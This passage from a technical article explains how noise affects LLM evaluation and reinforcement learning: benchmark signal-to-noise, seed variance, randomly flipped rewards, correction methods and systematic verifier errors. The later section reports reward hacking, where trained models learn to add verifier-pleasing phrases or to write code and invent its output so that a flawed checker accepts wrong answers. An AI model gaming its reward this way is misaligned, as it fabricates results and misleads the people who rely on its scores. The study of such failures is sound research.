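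The full study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, and either 375 or 465 models, since the abstract and the introduction give different counts. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, accounting for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The table gives results for using 150-million-parameter models to rank the 1-billion-parameter ones. It compares each benchmark's usual score, such as the share of correct answers, with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

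| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% | 48.0 | 80% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
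| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 77% | 31.5 | 84% |

With the usual score, the two mathematics benchmarks are no better than a coin toss at identifying the better recipe, because small models solve so few of the problems that their scores hardly depend on the recipe. Bits per byte can improve long before a model gets its first answer right, and switching to it raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. But bits per byte is used to rank both the small and the large models. The 90% decision accuracy on Minerva MATH therefore means that small models predict which large model will assign higher probability to the correct answers, which may not be the one that solves more problems.

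Heineman and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of smaller models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Prediction errors were larger on benchmarks where the large model's score fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.65). Scoring in bits per byte reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, gives modest gains and requires no extra training. With 60-million-parameter models as predictors, it raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more pairs out of 300 in the right order. Most individual benchmarks improved by less than a point, and a few got slightly worse. Averaging the smaller models' checkpoints also reduced the prediction error for the 13-billion-parameter model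 on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

Choosing subtasks improved decision accuracy somewhat more. The team ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. The top 16 gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test. On AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, six subtasks gave a decision accuracy 5 points higher than the full set.

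Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low signal-to-noise ratio may be a sign of poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence. Dropping subjects also changes what the test measures, because a recipe's gains on those subjects no longer count toward its score.

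Two limits apply to all the ranking results. The "large" models had only about 1 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the rankings would hold for models a hundred times larger. Every checkpoint also answers the same questions, so the measured noise doesn't include the variation that would come from choosing different questions.

### Luck in the training run

A recipe's score also depends on its random seed. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. With one run per recipe, the difference between two recipes then has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many questions the test contains. On 500 questions, combining this with the 1.4 points from the choice of questions in the earlier example gives a total standard error of 2 points.

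The training seed matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On Natural Questions, significant differences were more common than they would be by chance between equally good models, so the seeds had led to models of different quality. Such differences were less common on HellaSwag. So an error bar based only on the questions can be about right for comparing two finished models but too small for comparing the recipes that produced them.

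*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* describes a 2026 experiment in which Thomas asked which of several changes to a small model, with 163 million parameters, improved it by more than this luck could explain. Thomas had tried each change in a single run and compared its loss on a test set with that of a single baseline run, which was 3.692. The loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the actual text.

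Repeating the baseline with the same seed produced an identical model, down to the last bit. Thomas then trained six more models with the baseline recipe but different random numbers, and every one did better than the original baseline. The seven distinct runs averaged 3.674, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. Measured against that average, the improvements look rather different:

| Change | Loss | Gain over the original baseline | Gain over the seven-run average |
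|---|---|---|---|
| New learning-rate schedule | 3.602 | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| No dropout | 3.641 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| Different weight decay | 3.643 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Attention biases | 3.669 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Gradient clipping | 3.678 | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| Full numerical precision | 3.679 | 0.013 | −0.005 |

The top three beat every run of the unchanged recipe. The apparent gains from the other three are about as large as one would expect if the baseline had scored low by chance.

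Thomas is more optimistic about changes that leave the initial weights alone. Three runs with the same initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.015 for three runs where all the random numbers changed. Starting both recipes from the same weights therefore removes some of the random variation, just as giving two models the same questions does. Judged against the smaller standard deviation, the learning-rate schedule, the removal of dropout and the new weight decay all look like real improvements.

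But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The shared starting weights also came from the unluckiest of the seven runs, and a change that helps from a bad start may help less from a good one. Thomas doesn't claim statistical rigour, and notes that each run cost more than $50. The apparent gain from gradient clipping was 0.014. If that gain is real and the standard deviation is 0.012, detecting it with 80% power would take about twelve runs with clipping and twelve without, and cost over $1,200. The gain from the learning-rate schedule is about six standard deviations, so one run of each recipe was enough to detect it.

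## Reinforcement learning with rewards flipped at random

Reinforcement learning makes thousands of small updates, so it should tolerate much noisier scores than choosing between two training recipes does. Several teams have measured how much noise it tolerates by randomly reversing some of a nearly perfect verifier's verdicts during training. One model lost only about 4 percentage points when 40% of the verdicts were wrong. Others lost up to 30 points, and one collapsed at a lower error rate.

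### Youden's J

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a (its false positive rate) and rejects a right answer with probability b (its false negative rate). Suppose also that these rates are the same for all answers, so the errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A wrong answer then earns a on average, and a right answer earns 1 − b. The difference is *Youden's J*:

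J = 1 − a − b

If the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = a + J × true reward

The constant a is part of every answer's expected reward, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving only the J term. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers score 0.7 higher than wrong ones on average, instead of 1 higher.

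A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, even if it accepts everything and so never rejects a right answer. A verifier with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites error rates for two real verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50. Experiments with random flips add much more noise, lowering J to 0.2 and below.

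### Learning, drift and unlearning

GRPO divides each difference from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's *advantage*. For the ith answer, with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

In the earlier example, where the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.58.

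Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many GRPO updates lead. In the simplest version of their analysis, p is the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. On average, the advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With a learning rate of η, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

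Every factor except J is positive, so wrong answers become steadily rarer if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to mean that, as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

At J = 0, training causes no systematic change, but the model's probabilities still drift at random because each update depends on a handful of sampled answers. Gene frequencies drift in much the same way in a small population.

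Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight answers per problem, and randomly flipped verdicts, independently for each answer. Each run had 1,410 steps, and they ran every setting with five random seeds. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt.

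| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results change in the predicted direction, and the gains shrink very roughly in proportion to J. The loss at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation suggests. According to the equation, such a verifier should push the model less than a tenth as hard as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation. As a model gets worse, it may write longer answers, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer over the length limit. This adds false negatives, which lower J further.

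The two rows with J = 0.3 show that J alone does not determine the speed of learning. False positives slow it more than false negatives here. Intuitively, if the verifier makes only false negatives, every answer it accepts is right. If it makes only false positives, accepting 70% of wrong answers, and the model is right 12.8% of the time, only about 17% of the accepted answers are right.

The equation is consistent with this result. At the start of training, σ is about 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so the model should learn more than twice as fast with the false negatives. With only eight answers per group, the advantage is closer to 25%, because the verifier with false negatives rejects all eight answers in most groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Rad and colleagues connect the result to a different prediction, that errors should disappear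 faster at the end of training if there are no false negatives. But that prediction favours the verifier with false positives, which did worse.

### What 40% flips should cost

If a verifier reverses 40% of its verdicts on right answers and 40% on wrong ones, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. According to the equation, a model that gets half of its answers right then learns at a fifth of the normal speed.

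The flips reduce the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers to a fifth of what it was, while individual rewards vary as much as before. Estimating the direction of an update as precisely as before therefore takes (1/0.2)² = 25 times as many answers.

The loss of information looks worse still. If right and wrong answers are equally likely, a perfect verdict carries 1 bit of information about whether an answer is right. A verdict that is wrong 40% of the time carries

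1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.03 bits

By this measure, the noise destroys 97% of the signal.

### Mathematics with 40% of questions flipped

Measured losses can be far smaller than that. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with various shares of the rewards reversed. For each flipped question, they reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards, so the noisy run achieved about 95% of the clean run's gain. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped, where J is 0.

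They used PPO, an older method than GRPO. In PPO, a second network called the critic predicts the expected reward, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction instead of a group average. Since the critic can learn the constant a, the argument about J should apply to PPO too.

The noise did so little harm for at least two reasons. The factor of 25 applies only if each update must be as precise as before. Training doesn't need that precision, just as the walker with a 51% signal didn't, so the relevant slowdown is closer to a factor of 5. The clean run's scores also levelled off within about 150 steps, so a slower run could then catch up.

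Rewards on different questions can also be evidence for the same change. If working step by step and stating the answer in the required form helps on most problems, every reward is evidence about whether to do so. The run used up to 128 questions per step, or as many as 19,000 in total. By the formula for small edges, a signal that is right 60% of the time can be reliably detected with only about 200 independent trials.

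Finally, the model probably had little to learn from the rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answers, and the model still peaked at 70.2% on MATH-500. Its score later fell because it kept revisiting its reasoning and ran out of space before giving a final answer. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brought out reasoning habits the model had acquired in pretraining, the earlier stage where it learned to predict text. If so, 0.03 bits per reward may be plenty for choosing a better habit but far too little for learning new mathematics. Some models improve with completely random rewards, as a later section describes.

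A model without those habits may have more trouble. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of questions flipped. J was 0.4, twice its value in the successful Qwen run, and the equation predicts only slower learning at that level, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, and note that the model did poorly even with clean rewards. That is plausible, but it means that a developer cannot predict from J alone whether a run will collapse.

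How much the flips lowered Qwen's score is also uncertain. The 3.8-point gap is roughly two standard errors on a test of 500 questions, and using each run's peak score adds some luck to both results. On two harder tests, the model trained with 20% flips reached a higher peak than the one trained with clean rewards, which is more likely to be chance than a benefit of noise.

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen on open-ended questions, using learned reward models as verifiers, and found that training was less robust to verifier errors. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers on 200 questions. The model trained with an 85% accurate verifier had a net win rate of only 4% against the model trained with a 75% accurate one, but about 25% against the model trained with a 65% accurate one.

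The 65% accurate verifier had a J of about 0.3 if its errors were equally common in both directions, which is higher than the 0.2 of the mathematics run that did so well. But its errors were not random, and its scores clustered near the middle of the scale, so good and bad answers received similar rewards. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

### Flipping whole groups or single answers

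Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to do less harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). They trained models with GRPO on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. They flipped test results in four ways, each at a rate of 10%, and drew new random flips every time a problem came up. The table gives the final validation reward, measured without flips.

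| What one flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 | 0.609 |
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, for all answers to a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all answers to a problem | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping the rewards of single answers reduced performance by 2 to 5 points, while flipping those of whole groups caused no measurable drop. The evidence is thin, because most of these settings were run with only one or two seeds. But the pattern is similar in both models, and the arithmetic of GRPO may explain it.

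Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f = J times the clean one. If all the answers in a group are equally good, their advantages are zero with or without the flip.

Random flips of individual rewards create differences in reward between equally good answers. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right. With clean rewards, the model learns nothing from this group. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer receives the wrong reward. When exactly one does, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65, so the algorithm strongly discourages a correct answer. These errors cancel out on average, but they add noise. They also become more common as the model improves and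 gets more questions entirely right.

A PPO critic does not magnify a reward this way when it differs from the others in its group, so Lv and colleagues could be right about PPO even though flipping the rewards of individual answers is worse for GRPO.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six seeds per setting. They averaged the rewards from two evaluations late in training. Without noise, the average was 0.890, and the noisy runs came within 1 point of it at every rate they tried from 5% to 20%. The average was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above.

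The uncertainty is larger than most of these losses. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval accounts for variation between seeds but not for the choice of the 90 validation problems, so a loss of several points on other problems is quite possible.

With 40% of rewards flipped, the model solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% after training on clean rewards. Given 16 attempts per problem, it did as well as the clean model. It could still find the solutions but did so less reliably, which is roughly what we would expect if the flips had slowed learning.

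Plesner and colleagues did not flip the penalty of −0.25 for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn to format its answers even at a flip rate of 50%. Many early answers failed to finish within the length limit, so some of the improvement from 0.487 may reflect better formatting rather than better programming.

They also ran a small test in another field, training Qwen3 8B on multiple-choice science questions with a different algorithm. The best score was 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of rewards flipped, compared with 54.0% before training. With one seed per setting and 198 test questions, this shows only that the model could improve despite the noise.

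Whole-group flips cannot show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. Swapping the two rates does not change how likely a set of advantages is to be preserved, reversed or erased, apart from the effect of the format penalty. Independent flips, as in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, can show the difference.

### When noise changes the destination

The "rate, not fate" claim assumes unlimited training under idealised conditions, but real runs have limited budgets. In the Python experiment, the model with a J of 0.3 had made between 23% and 40% of the clean run's gain when training stopped. The data were consistent with all the runs with a positive J eventually reaching the same result, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that 1,410 steps were not enough to tell.

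A noisy run can also take much longer to catch up than J suggests. They estimate that a J of 0.5 requires about twice as many steps. That holds when the model gets around half of its answers right, but the slowdown grows as errors become rare. After t steps, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives. With 40% of rewards flipped, these formulas imply that getting down to 1% wrong answers takes about 12 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reaching 0.01% takes about 120 times as many.

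#### The KL penalty

Many training runs include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the model from changing too much, but it also opposes changes that the reward favors. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the model stays closer to its starting point than it would with clean rewards.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the model then settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards. Their formula for the final state of a given question can be written as

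odds of a right answer = starting odds × exp(J / (βσ))

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and 40% flips, training multiplies the odds by about 55. If the model starts out right half the time, it ends up right about 98% of the time, so the noise hardly matters. If it starts out right 1% of the time, it stops at about 36%, although a perfect verifier would take it almost to 100%. Longer training will not close this gap, but a weaker penalty will narrow it.

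Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own equation. With a KL penalty, the sharp change at J = 0 becomes gradual, and the final error rate depends on J, the penalty and where the model started. The penalty also limits the damage from a misleading verifier, but it cannot make such a verifier useful.

Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Those runs had a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, so the theory would predict a lower final score. But they also lacked clipping, a standard safeguard, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

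#### Clipping

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Once an answer's probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction, the algorithm ignores further pushes in the same direction. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not affect the main trend if the steps are small enough, because the limits then rarely take effect.

The simple arithmetic no longer holds with larger steps. The limits on increases and decreases take effect at different points, so reversing a group's advantages no longer produces an exactly opposite update. Plesner and colleagues therefore warn against treating noise as just a smaller step size. The 6-point recovery suggests that clipping can help a noisy run, perhaps by limiting the harm from a single bad batch.

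#### Answers the model never produces

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If the model has no chance of answering a question correctly, p is 1 and the equation gives no movement with any verifier. A perfect verifier gives all the wrong answers the same reward, so the model learns nothing. Random false positives make this worse by giving some wrong answers a higher reward than others, so the updates are pure noise.

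Training can also lose correct answers that are rare. A solution with a probability of one in a thousand will appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, and between appearances, random drift can make it even rarer before the reward strengthens it. The equation doesn't capture this drift because it describes the average of many updates. The risk is greatest for hard questions, where a noisy reward also provides the least information.

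### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, the expected reward formula can be solved for the true reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the *backward correction*:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / J

With 40% flips, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = +3 and a rejected answer gets (0 − 0.4)/0.2 = −2. A right answer, which the verifier accepts 60% of the time, averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. A wrong answer, which it accepts 40% of the time, averages 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, although each individual corrected reward is off by 2 or 3.

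The correction increases the variance of the rewards. The rewards for accepted and rejected answers used to differ by 1 and now differ by 5, so the variance is 25 times as large. In general, it grows by a factor of 1/J². If 49% of verdicts are wrong, J is 0.02 and the corrected rewards are +25.5 and −24.5. A small mistake in the estimated error rates then has a large effect on the rewards, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

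Backward correction stretches all the rewards by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount, so it adds no information about which answers are right. GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, so ordinary GRPO would produce the same update with or without the correction. Both Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply their corrections outside that normalization. There the stretching can restore the balance between the reward and a KL penalty, which may recover some of the accuracy that would otherwise be permanently lost to noise.

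The *forward correction* by Cai and colleagues changes the weight of each answer in the update and leaves the rewards as they are. An accepted answer gets the weight b, and a rejected one gets b − 1. If b = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, right answers become more likely.

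Forward correction requires only the false negative rate, whereas backward correction requires both error rates. Forward correction also keeps the weights between −1 and 1, so they don't become very large as J shrinks. But the average update still shrinks in proportion to J, so a very noisy verifier requires many more answers.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They trained four models this way and compared their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, using five seeds.

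| Model | Rule-based checker only | Second opinions used as rewards | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction gained between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using the second opinions directly as rewards did worse than the checker for three of the four models, probably because the language model accepts some wrong answers. Those false positives train the policy directly if they count as rewards, but do less harm if they only shift the estimate of one error rate.

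The largest gains El Mansouri and colleagues report from a backward-type correction are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. They used existing reward models as verifiers and estimated the models' error rates from data.

Cai and colleagues saw the largest improvement in an artificial test, where they set the false positive rate to 20% and made the false negative rate either 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. J was therefore 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score was 20.3% before training. Training without correction lowered it to 17.6%, while training with backward correction raised it to 31.2% and training with forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

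According to the simple theory, a verifier with a positive J for every format should not have made the model worse. Backward correction treats every accepted answer alike, so it cannot have helped by identifying the wrong verdicts. Much of the benefit probably came from bypassing GRPO's usual normalization, and the same gain might not appear in a setup where uncorrected training already works.

Estimated error rates need not be exact. In a test with true rates of 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Cai and colleagues found that forward correction worked about equally well over a range of assumed false negative rates. Backward correction did well when they underestimated the errors but got worse when they overestimated them, because the assumed J was then too small and the rewards were scaled up too much. Forward correction is therefore safer when the rates are uncertain, and with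 backward correction it is safer to estimate low.

Neither method can correct errors that follow a pattern the error rates do not describe. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

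## Reinforcement learning with systematic grading errors

In the experiments with random flips, the policy could earn more reward only by giving more right answers, because nothing else about an answer affected the verdict. Real verifiers, however, make systematic mistakes. A program that compares text may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and a language model acting as a judge may accept wrong answers written in a certain style. If the policy can produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, training teaches it to produce them. One verifier can therefore improve the policy while another with the same error rate makes it worse.

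### How an error rate changes during training

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly. Two verifiers each accept every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, so Youden's J is 0.8 for both. One accepts wrong answers at random, while the other accepts those that contain a certain phrase, which the model uses in 20% of its answers, whether right or wrong.

With the random verifier, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.2 on average, so the model gradually learns to answer correctly. With the other verifier, any answer containing the phrase earns 1, while other answers earn 0.2 on average because 20% of them are right. The easiest way to earn more is to use the phrase more often. As the phrase spreads, the false positive rate climbs from 20% toward 100%, and J falls from 0.8 toward 0. Once every answer to a question contains the phrase, all the rewards are equal and the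 model learns nothing more from that question under GRPO.

If the phrase is harmless, accuracy levels off roughly where it was when the phrase took over. But if the phrase belongs to a habit that leads to wrong answers, accuracy falls, possibly to far below where it started.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced all of these outcomes by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They used an algorithm closely related to GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on adding and subtracting decimal numbers, then tested the models on 500 new questions.

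| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain conversational word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
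| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model still ended 13.5 points behind, but 500 steps may have been too few for it to catch up.

The two words had such different effects because they changed the models' behaviour in different ways. With the conversational word, the models wrote the word and then solved the problem much as before, so accuracy rose for a while and levelled off. With the programming word, they learned to write program code and then invent its output, since they could not run it. The verifier rewarded the invented numbers as highly as correct ones. These results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

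A verifier can do more harm even when it makes fewer errors. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, limiting it to those above the right value or those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because a one-sided tolerance rewards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

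False negatives were much less dangerous, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved as usual, but later. However, if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model has no way to avoid rejection and learns nothing about that subject.

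### Which features take over

Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 models to find out when a rewarded feature causes collapse. Each model's verifier accepted any answer containing a particular short phrase. They recorded how often the phrase appeared before training and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give answers containing the phrase. This value is positive if those answers tend to be better than others to the same question. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

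| Habit the phrase belongs to | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| Carrying a sum forward | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| Announcing a check of the result | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Repeating the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the findings in a rule that the damage follows the feature's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage. However, this product does not rank the runs by outcome. It is most negative for the run that collapsed, which fits the rule, but it is also negative for the run that did best and positive for the two that levelled off.

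Considering the two factors separately works better. A frequent phrase spreads quickly because the verifier rewards it often, and its conditional advantage then indicates whether the result is a plateau or a collapse. A rare phrase usually spreads only if it accompanies good answers. If it accompanies bad ones, it tends to die out while the model learns the task. The third and fourth phrases differ only by about a factor of two in frequency, yet one model reached 89% and the other 2%. A developer could not safely predict such a result from the verifier's error rate, or even from frequency and conditional advantage, which they can calculate only for features they have thought to look for.

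A feature does no harm if the model never produces it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions, the model never wrote the programming word, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect.

For models to exploit the feature, it must also earn more reward than trying to solve the problem. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the programming word only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. A plausible explanation is that invented outputs then earned about 0.5 on average, while ordinary answers earned an average reward equal to their accuracy, which soon passed 50%. Qwen was already close to that level before training, with an accuracy of 21% at the temperature used in training but 53% at a lower one. When the verifier accepted these wrong answers 80% of the time, Qwen began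 to collapse and then started to recover after about 100 steps.

Occasional checks by a perfect verifier helped, but how many the models needed depended on the error. When the perfect verifier graded every tenth step, most models that had plateaued without it were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the models kept the feature that the flawed verifier rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, which produced no updates, so the models learned only from the steps graded by the perfect verifier.

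### Wrong answer keys

Verifiers also make systematic errors when the answer key is wrong. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when trained entirely on wrong answers, had a MATH-500 score within 5 points of the score it reached when trained on correct ones. They took the wrong answers from the model's own mistakes.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. They had a stronger model list every valid answer to each question, compared the labels with those lists, and removed the 16.4% of labels judged correct. That left 12,769 questions with wrong keys. The filter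 may have missed some correct labels, since finding 8 in a sample of 20 would be quite unlikely if only 16.4% were correct. However, they found no mistakes in a final sample of 100 of the filter's judgments.

The same model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when trained on the cleaned-up wrong answers than when trained on correct ones, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

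The correct labels probably explain only part of the earlier result. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. If the drop grows evenly between those levels, having 16% of the labels correct would add about 1.5 points, but the two studies differ by about 4 points on MATH-500. In both studies, the model improved somewhat on its first attempts, and both used a model that improves with very little guidance.

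#### Why a model's own mistakes make bad labels

When the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false negative rate is 100% and Youden's J for that question is minus the false positive rate. If the model never gives the key's answer, the false positive rate is 0, every answer earns 0, and the question has no effect on training. But if the key's answer makes up 30% of the model's wrong answers, J is −0.3, and training on the question makes that wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

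The reward during training does not reveal systematic grading errors. Zhu and Kang's model earned about two and a half times as much reward when the answer keys were its own mistakes as when they were correct, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of wrong key directly in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the keys with either text the model was unlikely to produce or wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

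| Wrong keys | Text the model rarely produces | The model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes did more harm than unreachable keys at every level, though the difference was small when between 30% and 70% of the keys were wrong. At 90%, keys taken from the model's mistakes left it worse than before training, while with unreachable keys, the 80 remaining correct ones were enough for a gain of 11 points. On three tests of science and general knowledge, scores under the two kinds of wrong key were already 8 points apart at 50%.

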